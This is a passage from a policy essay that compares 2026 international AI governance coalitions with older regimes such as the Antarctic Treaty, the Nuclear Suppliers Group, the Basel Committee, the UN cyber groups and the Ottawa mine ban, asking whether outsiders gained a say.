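Abecassis and colleagues accept that these countries are dependent and conclude that they should act quickly. The OECD.AI post adds that a group of mid-sized economies can still afford the training costs, but that the barriers will probably grow. This is a good reason to start soon if the project can succeed, but it does not explain how the members would get through the first few years if Washington objected.

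Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, has a more modest aim. In her Chatham House speech, *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, she compared computing power to the essentials that a country should be able to obtain in a crisis. She argued that Europe needs enough of it to function when markets fail or politics changes, and that this "has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI". Rachman's objection has less force against this plan, because a country can run its tax office and hospitals on older chips and an open-weight model even if it never catches up with OpenAI. But Finland helped to launch the Call, and if its foreign minister does not want to join the race, the builders of a joint model may have to find money elsewhere.

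In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Cambridge researcher Siyi Liu favours groups of countries that each supply a different part of one product. Liu rejects complete self-reliance as an illusion. For example, in optical parts for AI chips, the French company Soitec makes a base material, Israel's Tower Semiconductor makes wafers, and Lumentum of the United States and Sweden's Sivers make lasers. No country controls the whole chain, so each has a reason to keep the others supplied.

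Liu also gives an example of a partner breaking that trust. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Building a supply-chain coalition costs less than building a frontier model, and the coalition could start with existing companies. It would give its members some protection against being cut off, but they could not easily use it to put pressure on the US government, because in this example an American company is part of the chain.

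### The temptation of a separate deal

Joint action also depends on members staying when outsiders make them individual offers. Suppose ten countries share the cost of a $3 billion model equally, and each values having it at $400 million. Each pays $300 million, for a net gain of $100 million. If the United States then offers one of them access to American models worth $250 million, on condition that it leaves the project, that country does better by accepting.

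The other nine now pay $333 million each, so each country's gain falls to $67 million. If a second country leaves, the remaining eight each pay $375 million and gain $25 million. After a third departure, the cost per member rises to $429 million, more than the model is worth to them, and the project ends. Washington then has no rival project to break up, so it has less reason to keep its offers generous. All ten countries may end up worse off than if they had stayed together, even though each of the three that left made a sensible choice.

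These numbers are invented, but governments do face this incentive. The UAE negotiated its own terms for chips. Norway agreed with Canada in March to explore joint models, then joined Pax Silica in May. Norway may see no conflict between the two, and so far there is none. It could have to choose between them if the State Department sends its draft letter against "duplicative initiatives".

Proponents of joint models reply that cooperation need not be directed against the United States. The OECD.AI post cites the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which supercomputing centres from several countries, including the United States, work together on large models for science. Washington has less reason to break up a project like that, but the other members also gain less independence from it, because the American centres remain subject to US law.

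The other reply is to make membership worth keeping. The OECD.AI post recommends sharing costs and benefits fairly, through funding, contributions in kind and licences to use the results. Collecting payment at the start would also help. If each of the ten countries had already paid a non-refundable $300 million, it would compare a model worth $400 million to it with a $250 million offer, and stay. Washington would have to offer more than $400 million to each country it wanted to leave. ECFR's plan to exchange access to computers could have a similar effect, because a country that left would lose the use of the other members' computers.

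## Did outsiders gain a say in earlier regimes begun by small groups?

A country that is outside a small group, or has little influence inside it, may hope to gain more of a say over time. The AI groups of 2026 are too new to show whether this happens, but five older regimes also began with a limited set of states and have had decades to change. All five are well known and have survived, so they may make closed groups look more adaptable than they usually are.

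| Regime | Founders | Who can join | Later membership | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee on bank supervision, 1974 | Central bank governors of the Group of Ten | Those the committee invites | 13 jurisdictions in early 2009, now 28 | A financial crisis |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | Seven exporters | States every member accepts | 48 members in 2026, without India | Probably the need for new exporters to follow the rules |
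| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 12 states active in Antarctica | Any UN member, but only active researchers vote | 57 parties in 2024, 29 with a vote | Demonstrated capability |
| UN expert groups on cyber security, 2004 | 15 states | States the UN Secretary-General picks | 25 states, then a second group open to all | A rival forum |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | A core group of middle powers | Any state that accepts the ban | 164 parties in January 2018 | Open membership from the start |

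### A vote in return for research

The twelve countries that negotiated the Antarctic Treaty had all been active on the continent during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme of 1957–58. Any UN member can accede to the treaty, but a new party gets a vote only if it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by building a station or sending an expedition.

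By 2024, 29 of the Antarctic Treaty's 57 parties had a vote, according to *Antarctic Treaty* by NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks. Seventeen of the 29, including Brazil and China, were not founders. Every decision requires consensus, so a newcomer with a vote can block a proposal, just as the United States can.

The founders kept some advantages. They keep their votes permanently, however little research they do, while a later entrant has a vote only as long as it stays active. The Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty* quotes this condition from the treaty. Seven states also had territorial claims, which the treaty leaves in place while prohibiting new ones. A newcomer cannot change that arrangement without the claimants' consent.

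Even so, the written test gives an outsider something to aim for and makes a refusal harder to justify. Pax Silica's members had a strategic asset too, but they also needed an American invitation.

### India's waiver and its missing seat

India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. Canada and the United States said India had diverted material for it from peaceful trade, and seven countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). These were nearly all the countries with the necessary technology and industry. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* lists them as the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union.

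The group now looks for members that can export nuclear goods, accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities and have a good record on non-proliferation. They should also belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or a nuclear-weapon-free zone, according to *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a comment piece in the Pakistani newspaper The News. India has a nuclear industry, but it also has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT.

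On 6 September 2008 (NTI, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*), the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept full inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, the United States had pressed for the exemption while some members hesitated, and suppliers agreed to keep the group informed of their transfers to India. India could now buy from members while keeping its nuclear weapons, but it still had no part in writing the group's rules.

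Sood explains in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* that the waiver encouraged India to seek membership of this group and three other export control regimes. India applied to this group in 2016. Indian officials said that at least 32 countries spoke in India's favour at that year's meeting in Seoul, which would be two-thirds of today's members. But the group works by consensus, and diplomats told the Indian newspaper The Hindu that China tried to prevent any discussion, Brazil and Turkey wanted agreed criteria first, and Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland raised the NPT.

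China, which joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group after its founding, helped to keep India out. Several other objectors were middle powers, which had no obvious reason to give up their principles for India's sake. The group never reached consensus on India or on Pakistan, which also applied in 2016, according to the Arms Control Association's *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* India was still collecting statements of support in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

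The Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India was easier to grant than membership because it gave the suppliers a customer. Membership would give India a veto over future rules and over Pakistan's application. A veto can't always stop a member from acting alone, though. In 2001, Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India after 32 of the group's 34 members had declared that doing so would contradict Russia's commitments.

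### The Basel Committee before and after the financial crisis

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974 after bank failures, notably that of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany. Its best-known standards deal with capital, the money a bank needs to absorb losses. The 1988 accord set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Virtually every country with active international banks introduced it, according to the Basel Committee's official history, though most of them had no vote on it.

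The Basel Committee consulted some outsiders. *The Political Economy of Basle II and Implications for Emerging Economies* (2003) objected that the committee's consultative group of developing and transition economies had no decision-making power. It also argued that large banks based in member countries had too much influence on the next accord, Basel II, and that the accord would probably reduce lending to developing economies.

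In the early 2000s there was also talk of an "Asian Basel" as an alternative to the Basel Committee, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority supported the idea. *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting* (Walter 2019) credits Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, with preventing it through personal diplomacy. The threat of a rival forum got Asian governments more attention but no seats on the committee.

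The financial crisis of 2007–2008 changed that. Basel II had let banks calculate some of their risks with their own models, and Ortino argues in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* that the committee's standards contributed to the crisis. In November 2008 the United States invited 13 countries from outside the G7 to a summit of G20 leaders, and the leaders called on the main financial standard-setters to review their membership.

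The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision kept a narrow membership for 34 years, then more than doubled it in three months. In March 2009 it invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, South Korea, Mexico and Russia to join (Basel Committee, 2009). In June it added Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey, Hong Kong and Singapore (Basel Committee, 2009).

The crisis explains the timing of the expansion, but *Basel Committee extends membership to G-20*, from the trade publication Risk.net, suggests that it was also partly defensive, to keep the committee from being left behind as the G20 took charge. The committee also had an interest in wider membership because its standards are not legally binding, and Ortino points out that countries may more readily accept and apply a standard they helped to write.

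### Did the new members gain influence?

Duvvuri Subbarao, who headed India's central bank from 2008 to 2013, wrote that advanced economies would agree on a deal before the formal meeting and present it for approval, so emerging markets had "a vote but not a voice". N. S. Vishwanathan, a later deputy governor of the bank, thought this was slowly changing and that others were hearing emerging markets' views "to an extent".

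Walter finds that new members could sometimes get results when they had allies among the old ones. Between 2009 and 2011, emerging economies worried that new capital rules would make trade finance scarcer and more expensive. European members and development banks shared the concern, and the committee resolved it to their satisfaction. In 2017, opposition from both advanced and emerging members helped preserve national authorities' freedom to treat their own governments' bonds as risk-free.

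Walter thinks many emerging economies accept limited influence because their regulators learn a lot from the meetings. This is plausible, though some of his evidence comes from private conversations with officials, who may overrate meetings they attend. The same benefit could attract a small country to an AI group it cannot expect to steer.

Countries still outside the Basel Committee adopt its standards anyway. A 2015 survey found that 90 of 100 non-member jurisdictions had at least partly implemented Basel II or were doing so, according to *Basel Standards and Developing Countries* by MFW4A, a partnership on African finance. Jones and Zeitz, in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, find that most non-members adopt the standards shallowly and selectively. Jones and Knaack (2019), in *Global Financial Regulation*, still see a rigid division between countries that set standards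 and countries that adopt them. The committee's expansion let about a dozen more jurisdictions help set standards, while the rest remained outside.

### Two UN groups on cyber security

According to Tikk in *Cyber arms control and resilience*, Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998, six years before the first group of governmental experts met. The Cyber Policy Portal lists 15 members for each of the first three groups, 20 for the fourth and 25 for the fifth. The fourth group wrote the 11 voluntary norms of 2015, but the fifth deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the law of war.

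In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to every UN member. According to the United Nations, a General Assembly committee approved it by 109 votes to 45, with 16 abstentions. The committee also approved an American proposal for another expert group, by 139 votes to 11, according to CADE's *UN General Assembly decides to continue GGE and establish an open-ended group*. The UN has 193 members, so at least 55 must have voted for both. Those governments declined to choose between the Russian and American forums. Kazakhstan later likewise declined to choose between Pax Silica and China's AI organisation.

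The two groups met in parallel, and in 2021 both reaffirmed the 11 norms. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes that expert group as the last. A second open group ran from 2021 to 2025, and *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) covers its work. Its successor is a permanent body, which Digital Watch tracks in *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*.

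The open forum therefore outlasted the closed one. It also gave companies, researchers and civil society a consultative meeting, according to a UNODA fact sheet. But the newcomers had first endorsed norms that 20 states had written, and they gained entry because Russia needed their votes in a dispute between great powers.

### A ban without the United States, China or Russia

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched negotiations on a landmine ban at a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. Fifty states took part, and by November Austria had circulated a draft treaty through its embassies. A core group of ten governments, including Mexico, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa, backed regional meetings to build support, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official history. Another page on the convention's site gives much of the credit to the International Campaign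 to Ban Landmines and the Red Cross. In December 1997, 14 months after the launch, 122 countries signed the treaty, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*.

The middle powers were the insiders this time. They set the terms, and any state that accepted a complete ban could join. By January 2018 the treaty had 164 parties, but the United States, Russia and China had stayed out, the Arms Control Association reports. The ICBL claims in *Treaty in Detail* that most non-parties have nevertheless stopped using, producing and transferring antipersonnel mines. The campaign is judging its own achievement, but if it is right, the treaty influenced governments that never agreed to it.

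That influence did not protect members from Russia, which kept using mines. In June 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty, and Poland and Finland were taking parliamentary steps to do the same, according to CFJC Today's *Anti-landmine advocates urge Canada to try keeping Ukraine, others in Ottawa Treaty*. They cited the Russian threat. Fifteen months later Finland helped to launch the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which, like the treaty, lacks Russia, China and the United States.

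### When pressure from outside works

Capability gave outsiders a vote in Antarctica because the treaty had promised them one, but it has not been enough to get India into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country can be important enough for a group to want its cooperation but too controversial to admit. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) says the suppliers need a policy on candidates outside the NPT partly because countries' ability to supply nuclear goods has changed, but it also cites India's and Pakistan's weapons-related capabilities.

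A small group that needs outsiders to comply with its rules has more reason to give them a say before they have done so. Most countries adopted the 1988 banking accord without a seat on the committee that wrote it, so the committee had little reason to offer them one. A country asked to apply an American rule on chips or models would do better to ask, before agreeing, for a role in revising it.

A crisis helps outsiders only if it weakens the insiders' claim to manage the problem alone. The financial crisis did this, and the G20 was ready to press for wider membership. The AI incidents of 2026 have so far led the United States and China to agree on a warning channel between themselves. A worse incident might have a different effect, especially if it began in a system that a small group had declared safe.

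To win outsiders a say, a rival forum needs a realistic chance of taking over the work. The UN's open cyber group had a majority of the General Assembly behind it, while the "Asian Basel" remained an idea. China's AI organisation already has members and a treaty, which gives Washington a reason to compete for countries, but Washington can do so by offering them better terms on chips without giving them a vote.

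### Where AI is different

The UN had expert groups on cyber security for 14 years before it opened the discussions to every member. An AI group that waited as long would admit outsiders well after the models it was founded to govern were out of use. The Basel expansion is more encouraging, because the committee acted within months of the G20's request. Outsiders who want to use such a moment need proposals ready beforehand.

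Private companies also have a larger role in AI. Antarctic research depends largely on governments, and nuclear exporters need their governments' permission. Banks are the nearest equivalent to AI developers, and Ortino blames the weakness of the Basel standards partly on regulators' reliance on the banks they regulated. AI rules could be weakened in the same way. But new members of the Basel committee at least supervised banks of their own, which gave the committee something it needed, whereas most middle powers could bring only data centres and users under a common AI rule.

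Software is also harder to check than a research station or a stock of uranium. Missing uranium shows up in the accounts, but someone can copy a model without anything going missing. An outsider therefore struggles to prove that it has followed a rule, and so to bargain for a seat by promising to follow it. The Indian Express suggests international verification based on monitoring compute, for the most capable systems only. That could reveal a large training run but would be much less useful for finding a stolen copy.

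### The closest matches among today's groups

Pax Silica most resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States helped to found both, and both bring suppliers together to protect sensitive technology. Unlike Pax Silica, the nuclear group included Washington's main rival from the beginning. Pax Silica is far easier to enter. India joined within about two months of its launch, having failed for ten years to get into the nuclear group. But Pax Silica's members can only decline to sign, and cannot block a decision as members of the nuclear group can. India's 2008 waiver is more like the UAE's terms for buying chips, since both countries gained access to a technology without a vote on the rules for it.

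The international network of AI testing institutes most resembles the Basel Committee, because in both, specialists write voluntary guidance that non-members can copy. Unlike bank supervisors, who can order a bank to hold more capital, most testing institutes cannot order a developer to do anything. If the network's methods became compulsory, countries outside it would have the same complaint that developing economies had about Basel.

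Like the open cyber group, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI gives every state a place while smaller groups continue their work. But the cyber expert groups belonged to the UN, so the General Assembly could decide whether to convene another. It has no such power over Pax Silica or the talks between Washington and Beijing. The Indian Express is less hopeful, concluding from cyber security that consensus norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part.

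The Call for Control most resembles the Mine Ban Treaty and shares some of its backers. Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and South Africa were five of the ten countries in the landmine core group, and all five were among the Call's first signatories. Each could give up its own mines, but none has a leading frontier model, so the nearest equivalent would be a binding promise not to buy or host models that had failed an agreed test.

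No existing AI group uses the Antarctic rule. The 2025 proposal for a core group at the AI summits was similar, but its test was technological leadership, which an outsider may need billions of dollars to achieve. A fairer version would give a vote to any country that did substantial work on testing models or investigating the harm they cause.

None of the five precedents began with only two countries, so they are a poor guide to the US-China dialogue. Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a better guide. China, which had nuclear weapons of its own to limit, came under pressure to join those talks, but the many other countries that a nuclear war would have harmed did not.
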